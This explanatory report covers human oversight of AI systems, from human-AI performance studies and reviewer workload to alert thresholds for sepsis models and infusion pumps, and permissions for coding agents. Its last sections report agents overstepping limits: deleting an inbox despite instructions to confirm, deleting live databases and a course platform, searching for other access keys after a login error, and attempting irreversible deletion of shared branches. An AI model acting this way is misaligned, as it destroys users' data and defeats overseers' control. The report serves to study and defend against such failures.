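In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used non-generative AI. On average, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies relative ability as the decisive factor. When people were better than the system, the pair beat them by 0.46, and when the system was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairing reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in content creation, and the experiments from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect.

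The same three researchers now run a meta-analysis that updates itself and covers only generative AI. Its October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and in these the pair fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone, or 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. In the experiments so far, better AI has not closed this gap. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems tested are probably older than those now on sale.

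The averages hide large differences between tasks. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 judgements that clinicians made about chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI support scored better than unaided clinicians but worse than the model alone, although two of the chest X-ray gains over unaided clinicians were too small to distinguish from zero. On a coding benchmark, however, people and an agent did better together than either did alone. Together they solved 31.11% of the problems, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone.

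People are often right where an AI system is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unaided people were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of items, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the model would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone. The researchers chose items that models found hard, so combining human and AI judgements may help less in routine work.

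It is hard to know when to believe the human and when to believe the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups that used measures of confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Even with the best selection rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Showing people the model's suggestions beforehand did not help either. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% for unaided groups but 20.6% for groups that had seen its suggestions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a related "dominance trap" in clinical data, where a system with a strong advantage can discourage the human corrections that the pair needs to outperform it.

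*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports the opposite mistake in a randomised study, where physicians left many of their AI assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. They improved modestly with the assistant but still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant.

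Two arrangements reduce the need to decide in each case whether to trust the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that people and the system assess each case independently, so that the system's advice cannot sway the human judgement, and that a person approve the final choice. The other arrangement is to divide the task. For example, a system might measure a tumour on a scan while a doctor finds out what treatment the patient would accept. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better when each handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because nobody has to guess whose answer to trust.

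### What an overseer needs

People's working conditions partly determine how much correct advice they keep and how many errors they catch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an available action that would reduce the risk (causal power), know enough to recognise the risk and choose that action (epistemic access), have enough self-control to carry it out, and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, adds time and expertise to this list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A deployer can turn these conditions into five checks.

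The overseer needs evidence other than the system's output. Someone reviewing a rejected insurance claim needs the claim file, because a risk score shows only whether the rejection is consistent with the score. The file is of little use, however, if it takes ten minutes to find and the reviewer has only two minutes.

The overseer also needs the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally override the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

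Reviewers need time as well. The Polish advisers had excessive workloads, so many would have struggled to question the categories even with their managers' support.

A competent operator understands both the task and the system. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions. Even an expert on domestic violence could have had the same difficulty without being told what a score meant.

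Finally, incentives must not punish careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without proper review. According to the EDPS, they had both the power and the understanding to override the system, so more training would not have solved this. Small differences in effort can have a similar effect. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, busy reviewers have a reason to accept. The deployer could also ask for explanations for a random sample of acceptances.

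Self-control also depends on how the deployer designs the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person can't stay attentive. Breaks and rotation may help, but a deployer should not treat inattention in such a job as a personal failing.

### Workload and second reviewers

Time is the easiest condition to check in advance. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They also wanted a clearer understanding of their role.

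A deployer can work out how many reviewers it needs by multiplying the number of cases a day by the minutes a proper review takes, then dividing by the minutes each reviewer has available a day. Suppose an insurer's system decides 1,200 claims a day, and a competent person needs four minutes to read a file and reach a view. The reviews would take 80 hours a day, so if each reviewer can spend five hours a day on them, the insurer needs 16 reviewers. If it has only four, they can spend only one minute on each claim. The insurer could then hire more people, use the system for fewer claims, or review 300 claims properly and accept that the other 900 are automated decisions, which is how the UK regulator would treat them.

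Even full staffing may achieve little. If the system is right on 95% of claims, and the reviewers keep 98% of its correct decisions and catch 40% of its errors, they would correct 24 claims a day and wrongly change about 23, a net gain of about one correct decision for 80 hours of work.

A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on how the two reviews are combined. Suppose two people with these same rates review every claim separately, and their mistakes are independent. If either can overturn the system, together they correct about 38 wrong decisions and overturn 45 right ones. If both must agree, they correct about 10 and overturn less than one right decision. Requiring agreement results in fewer errors overall but leaves 50 of the system's errors uncorrected, so it suits cases where wrongly overturning a decision is about as harmful as missing an error. In practice, reviewers tend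 to find the same cases hard, so the second one changes less than in this example.

The EDPS calls review by a second person the "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first one's decision afterwards, or the two can work in parallel without seeing each other's answers, so that the first judgement can't influence the second.

Deployers should separate some other roles too. A manager who has to meet a target for cases processed should not decide whether reviewers are overriding too often. An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. People who receive alerts only for information, like the principal at Kenwood High School, need to know who is responsible for acting on them.

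### Blaming an operator who had no real control

An operator who lacks these conditions may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, naming someone as the overseer does not make them responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor change.

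In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how such a role feels by having 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone and choose how to resolve ten critical situations. A support system left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with a choice, and thought they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about how professional operators would feel.

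Accuracy improved only when the system left the person a single action, and so no real choice. This is a problem for anyone who wants both safety and a responsible human. A designer could add a useless second option so that operators still feel responsible for outcomes they cannot affect. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which they say should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

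Operators can still be partly at fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's failure to make sure its drivers were watching the road. The EDPS advises organisations to look at working conditions first. If a controller misses a critical alert, they should ask why there were so many alerts before they ask why the controller missed one. A deployer can also check working conditions before anything goes wrong. If competent, motivated people cannot catch a known error under the normal workload, the deployer should change the job before holding anyone responsible for catching real errors.

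### When to remove the human check

Some human checks make results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it is likely to do harm. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

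For tasks with a clear right answer, the formula for joint accuracy supports the essay's argument unless physicians override the AI very selectively. But most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges, and a few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI. Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in AI companies. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgement and not replace it.

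A deployer has good reason to stop having people check individual decisions if their overrides do more harm than good on its own cases, even when reviewers have better evidence, more time or a narrower role. It will not learn this from normal operation, which shows only how the person and the system perform together. Khosravi and Huo recommend rerunning a random selection of cases with the person alone and with the system alone, and spending more of the budget on whichever comparison is harder to settle.

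The deployer must also check that the AI Act and data-protection law allow it to remove the person.

The best replacement for the check depends on the kind of error. A fixed limit can stop a system from paying a claim above a certain sum, and automatic shutdown suits a process that can stop safely. If the people affected can recognise an error, as a wrongly rejected claimant often can, a quick appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision may work better than a hurried review of every case. Sampled audits can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as a higher error rate for one group. The EDPS points out that these audits find harm only after it has happened, and may miss errors in cases outside the sample.

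The system can also pass unusual cases to a person, but the EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle. Simple external rules are safer, such as sending every claim with conflicting documents to a human.

A second AI system can review the first one's output, an approach that *First, do NOHARM* tested for medical advice. But the second system may make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues found a higher correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60) than between human errors and a model's (0.41).

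Whichever safeguard the deployer chooses, someone needs the authority to stop the whole system. If neither a safeguard nor a person could catch a serious error in time, the deployer should not automate the decision.

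## Setting thresholds and alerts for local conditions

Many AI systems produce a score, and the deployer decides how high the score must be before the system alerts anyone. A hospital program might score each patient's risk of a serious infection from 0 to 100. With a lower threshold, it catches more of the patients in danger but also raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common the infection is in that hospital and how many alerts the staff have time to answer, and the system's provider usually knows neither.

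### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Staff mostly notice positive predictive value, because they see the alerts and not the patients the system did not flag.

Suppose a hospital's wards hold 500 patients, and 10 of them develop a serious infection each day. The table compares two thresholds.

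| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 8 | 49 | 57 | 14% |
| Higher threshold (60% sensitivity, 97% specificity) | 6 | about 15 | about 21 | 29% |

Among the 490 patients who have no infection, a false-positive rate of 10% produces 49 false alerts and a rate of 3% produces about 15. Most alerts are therefore false at either threshold, even though the system classifies the great majority of patients correctly.

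Let *s* be the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *q* the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Then:

positive predictive value = *sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*))

Sensitivity depends only on the patients with the condition and specificity only on those without it, so neither has to change when the condition becomes more or less common. Positive predictive value depends on both groups, so it does change. If 50 of the 500 patients had an infection, the lower threshold would produce 40 true alerts and 45 false ones, so 47% of alerts would be true. If only 2 patients had one, about 3% would be true. The positive predictive value measured at a large referral hospital is therefore a poor guide to what a small community hospital should expect.

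### When fewer alerts find more cases

The lower threshold flags two more infected patients a day, but this helps them only if someone responds. If each alert takes ten minutes to review and staff have four hours a day for this work, they can review 24 alerts. At the higher threshold, they can review all 21 alerts and find all 6 infected patients flagged. At the lower one, they can review only 24 of the 57 alerts, which on average include 3.4 of the 8 infected patients flagged. The lower threshold finds more infected patients only if staff can review at least 43 alerts a day, which takes about seven hours.

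Staff may also respond to a smaller share of alerts as the number grows. They would find 5.4 cases a day by acting on 90% of 21 alerts, but only 4 by acting on half of 57. They would find more cases with the lower threshold only if they acted on more than about 68% of its alerts.

These figures assume that staff are equally likely to skip true and false alerts. Staff would catch more true alerts by reviewing the highest scores first, but this would in effect raise the threshold without anyone having approved or recorded the change. As with the gun detector in Baltimore County, the more sensitive setting may still be reasonable, provided the hospital pays for the extra reviewing hours.

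### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the electronic health records that many US hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records of 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted any score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

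The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Even if staff had responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers also measured the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. They obtained 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a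 clinician intervened, so it had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Those results describe the first version of the model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had done so. The second version performed better than the first at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

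The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Prevalence also affects how reliable alerts are. The model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were true (20% against 26%) because sepsis was less than a third as common there as at Oregon.

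Predictive value also depends on what counts as one alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local retraining at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston. It used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for an initial evaluation. Of the hospital stays flagged at least once, 14.5% involved sepsis. When the score was checked every hour, only 4% of the alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours. A doctor who receives repeated alerts about the same patient experiences a rate closer to 4%.

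A reader who sees a low average for the Epic model should check which version it covers. In April 2026, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from a review of studies published up to August 2025. Epic replied that most of those studies covered its first-generation models.

None of these tests measured whether patients did better. In a 2019 randomised trial of the first version with 598 emergency patients, those whose clinicians saw its alerts got antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. So a model that discriminates poorly can still be useful. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) describes a health system that made Epic's sepsis scores visible to clinicians in August 2024. Over the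 next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that the researchers' models predicted without the change. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. The comparison relies on data from before the change, so anything else that improved during those months could account for some of the difference.

### How people respond as alerts multiply

Alert fatigue may arise because people get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or because they grow used to an alert over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

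Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. The typical clinician accepted almost no drug alerts, so acceptance of those had little room to fall.

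If an additional reminder causes the 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding one can reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14% and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. But the study only compared clinicians with one another, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

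The evidence is mixed on whether people tire of a particular alert. Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. They cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Removing repeats and useless alerts therefore looks like a better first step than redesigning old alerts to seem new.

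A common way to remove repeats is to mute further alerts about a patient for several hours. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUROC of their hourly test from 0.62 to 0.53, which is little better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that were closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the muting, but it would need to test that rule as well.

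Poor timing also leads people to dismiss alerts. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart for another reason and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at the time. Moving the prompt later in the work might fix this, but raising the threshold would not.

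### Limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. Hospitals load "smart" pumps with a drug library, which lists standard concentrations and dose limits. Hospitals can adapt the library to the ward, patient group or body weight, as *Centralized Pump Monitoring System* explains. If a nurse programs a dose outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override, but if the dose is outside a hard limit, the nurse cannot start the infusion.

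Researchers at the pump maker Baxter examined 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions, using data from 2014 to 2020 (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*). The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. The most common kind warned of a large change in the rate of a running infusion, and nurses overrode 97.8% of these. Many of the overrides were probably correct, because nurses often change the rate on purpose to adjust a dose.

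Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts but 68% of what the researchers call "good catches", alerts that lead a nurse to reprogram the pump. The 68% may be too high, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even though a nurse can respond to one by leaving the library and running the pump in basic mode, which has no dose limits. The data also do not show whether the original doses would have harmed anyone.

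*Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (2026) reports that hospitals often set wide dose limits to reduce the number of warnings, which leaves room for overdoses within the permitted range. Its expert panel suggests wider limits only for groups of patients who often need unusual doses, and narrower ones for everyone else. For instance, a hospital might allow high opioid doses on its palliative-care ward but not on every ward. A hard limit suits a dose that no patient on the ward should receive, while a soft limit suits a dose that is unusual but sometimes right.

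Hospitals commonly judge their pumps by how often nurses use the drug library, and aim for 95% of infusions. Souza and colleagues found no significant difference in alert or override rates between institutions that met this target and those that did not. A hospital that tracks only library use could meet its target while nurses dismiss nearly every warning. Hospitals should also count overrides for each drug and limit, since a warning that nurses override 99 times in 100 probably has the wrong limit.

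### The configuration procedure

A deployer should begin with the provider's stated limits of use. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the second version of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis during that hour, when no blood count was available. No alert threshold can help these patients, so staff need another way to screen them.

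The deployer then tests the system on local data, starting with the inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. Before the test, the researchers matched each of the model's inputs to its equivalent in local records. They then retrained the model on about 250,000 local visits, and checked a random sample of 35 patient records to confirm that their data queries and sepsis definitions worked. The definition matters because the same 198,494 visits contained 5,832 cases under one common definition of sepsis and 2,366 under another. Hospitals should choose the definition before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that makes the system look better. They should also test the system separately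 in each department. The model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill and patients with sepsis are harder to tell from the others.

The deployer can choose a threshold by estimating how many alerts staff can review properly and finding the score that produces that number. It should not read the score as a probability. Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and that fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis even at very high thresholds. Different groups may also need different thresholds. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all visits, where it caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of visits, and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Claims about saved work need care too, because *Ten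 Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) attributes the reduction in radiologists' reading to the threshold that the screening programme chooses rather than to the technology itself.

Alert routing is the choice of who receives an alert, when and by what means. Each alert needs one person or team with the duty to act, and the Kenwood High School case shows the risk of copying in others for information. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent alerts from Epic's general model of patient deterioration directly to rapid response teams of critical care specialists. The teams saw 37.5% of high-risk patients after the change, up from 25.3%, and deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The researchers think that staff training and greater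 awareness also contributed to the fall in deaths.

The deployer should define a fallback before staff come to depend on the system. For a sepsis model, nurses might return to checking every patient against a short list of signs at fixed times. The deployer must plan for missing scores as well as complete outages, and settle who decides to switch to the fallback. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the model silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on alerts in this way also cannot easily switch off a faulty model.

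The system should then run silently beside existing practice, producing scores that nobody uses to make decisions. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists several uses for such a silent trial, including choosing thresholds and checking that the system fits the workflow. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's breast-screening system ran this way at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service, the new images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to change. Finding this out harmed no patients because the system's output did not affect their care.

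*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025 and notes that no formal guidelines exist for running them. Some trials measured only technical accuracy that was of little clinical use, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A deployer has to decide how long its trial should last, which depends on how often true cases occur. With 100 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The hospital with 10 infections a day would reach 100 cases in ten days, but a hospital with one a week would need almost two years and might have to accept a less certain estimate or combine its data with those of similar hospitals.

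A small live pilot can show how staff will respond to alerts, which a silent trial cannot do because staff don't see them. RWJBarnabas refined its alerts at one hospital before introducing them at ten more.

After these tests, someone with authority over both the system and staff time should approve the settings. A technical team that approves a threshold alone may commit nurses to hours of reviewing that they do not have. The record should give the software version, every setting, the test results, the expected number of alerts a day, the reasons for the choice and the approver's name. If the hospital later gets 50 alerts a day instead of the expected 21, staff can then see that something is wrong with the settings, the inputs or the forecast.

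Deployers should retest after each update, including updates to connected systems. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes how upgrades to a hospital group's record and pharmacy systems stopped its pumps from filling in infusion rates automatically. Staff complained, but initial questions about the upgrades produced no results until someone looked at the pump data, which showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. The hospitals then tested a fix on a separate copy of the system before installing it on the live one.

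The deployer can retest a new version by running the same saved cases through it and the old version, then examining every case where the alerts differ. If the differences matter, the deployer should choose the threshold again and repeat the silent run. It also needs a way to restore the old version if the new one fails.

An AI system's performance can change even when the system hasn't been updated. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 reached the United States, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Deployers therefore need to monitor performance while the system is in use as well as retest it after updates.

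### Common configuration errors

Wrong inputs can cause both false and missing alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. A skin cream could then set off a warning meant for tablets. If a rule instead checks whether a patient is already receiving a drug, the same mistake could suppress an alert, because the software would count the cream as treatment.

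Updates can remove alerts. An emergency department described in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* replaced its commercial drug database with a cheaper one. The new database covered fewer drugs and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or about drugs unsuited to a patient's disease. A doctor used to the old warnings could easily have taken their absence as a sign that a prescription was safe.

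*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Some hospitals had disabled alarms because nurses had been unable to cope with them. That may have been the right decision, but staff on the next shift need to know that the alarms are off.

| Error | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units or inputs | Values are too high or low by a constant factor; alerts fire for patients the rule should exclude, or never fire for one drug or ward | Compare a sample of inputs with the original records |
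| Vendor defaults left unchanged | Wards with very different patients share one threshold, and nobody can explain why; the number of alerts far exceeds the time available | Ask for the local test behind each setting |
| Silent updates | Alerts or failures rise or fall suddenly on a particular date; one type of alert disappears | Compare software versions and daily counts with the change record |
| Disabled alarms | One ward or device goes quiet while similar ones keep alerting | Compare live settings with the approved ones |
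| Untested fallback | Nothing shows until an outage, when staff wait or improvise | Switch the system off at a planned time and have staff use the fallback |

Missing alerts are harder to notice than excessive ones because nobody complains when an alert fails to appear. After each change, the deployer can test each important alert by entering a fictitious patient who should trigger it and confirming that the alert reaches the right person. This takes a few minutes per alert and tests the inputs, threshold and routing together.

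## Setting permissions and approvals for AI agents

Approval fatigue can do more direct harm than alert fatigue, because approving a harmful request triggers the harm, while ignoring a true alert only fails to prevent it. The agent also waits for an answer, so even harmless requests delay its work.

The model inside an agent acts by producing requests to use tools, such as a file editor or a mail program. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. A session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times, and the harness can pause for the user's approval before any step.

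Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, explain why the harness often requests approval for an action without being able to determine which files the action will change. When an agent edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness can identify the file and check it against a rule. But coding agents also use a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. In that case the harness has only the command's text, which may not reveal which files the command will change.

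### Rules, workspaces, credentials and spending

A deployer can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action run without approval, an ask rule makes the agent wait for a person to approve the action, and a deny rule blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an organisation using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can distribute one set of rules to all its developers. Claude Code enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic explains that written instructions influence what the model attempts but do not change what Claude Code allows.

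*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If the harness had enforced an ask rule on deletion, the agent would have had to wait for her approval.

A sandbox limits which folders an agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the settings the company uses for its own staff. Codex must work inside a sandbox. It can reach expected network destinations, cannot reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

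Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, matter as much as folders, because an agent can do whatever its credentials permit. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live ("production") database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted his course platform, also a live system. A deployer can avoid such deletions by giving the agent credentials that work only on a test system and having a person make changes to the live one.

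The deployer also has to remove other credentials from places the agent can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other access keys. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent took this vague request as permission for something irreversible and tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A deny rule on deleting shared work applies however the agent interprets the request.

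An agent that makes purchases needs a spending limit, because a rule that allows or forbids all purchases is too broad. If a traveller asks an agent to book a ride to the airport, a ban on spending blocks the booking, but permission for all spending also lets the agent buy a lounge pass that nobody requested. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the amount, the recipient or the purpose. The deployer can also set a cap on the payment card or cloud account, which applies even if the agent misunderstands its task.

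### What went wrong in 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness with no demonstrated harm yet. People choose what to post, so the reports show how agents fail but not how often.

Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the harness approve actions automatically, and in 31, including a few of those 80, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything the script contains. Clearer requests would not have helped users who had switched requests off. The researchers think people switch them off because the alternative is to answer hundreds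 of requests in a session.

Failures of the harness and its settings were more common, contributing to 218 reports. In 77, a rule for the built-in tools did not apply to shell commands, and in 52 a filter checked a command's text instead of its effect. Fixed policies were a cause in 130, because they were either too loose or so strict that people switched them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An exception that ended with the task might have prevented this.

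The reports also show the limits of written instructions. In 38 of them, the model did not follow an instruction that was still in its context. In 28, the instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long session, so a model that follows instructions more reliably would not have followed it either.

In the reports that show whether the user could recover, the harm was permanent in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. About 42% of the harmful cases reached beyond the project folder, so backing up that folder alone is not enough. The backup also needs to be somewhere the agent cannot write. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

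Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also records the state after each command so that the agent can inspect and reverse its own mistakes. It asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files, because a password leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from users. The developers ran these tests themselves, and YoloFS covers only files, so a deployer still has to control emails and payments in advance.

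### How people answer permission requests

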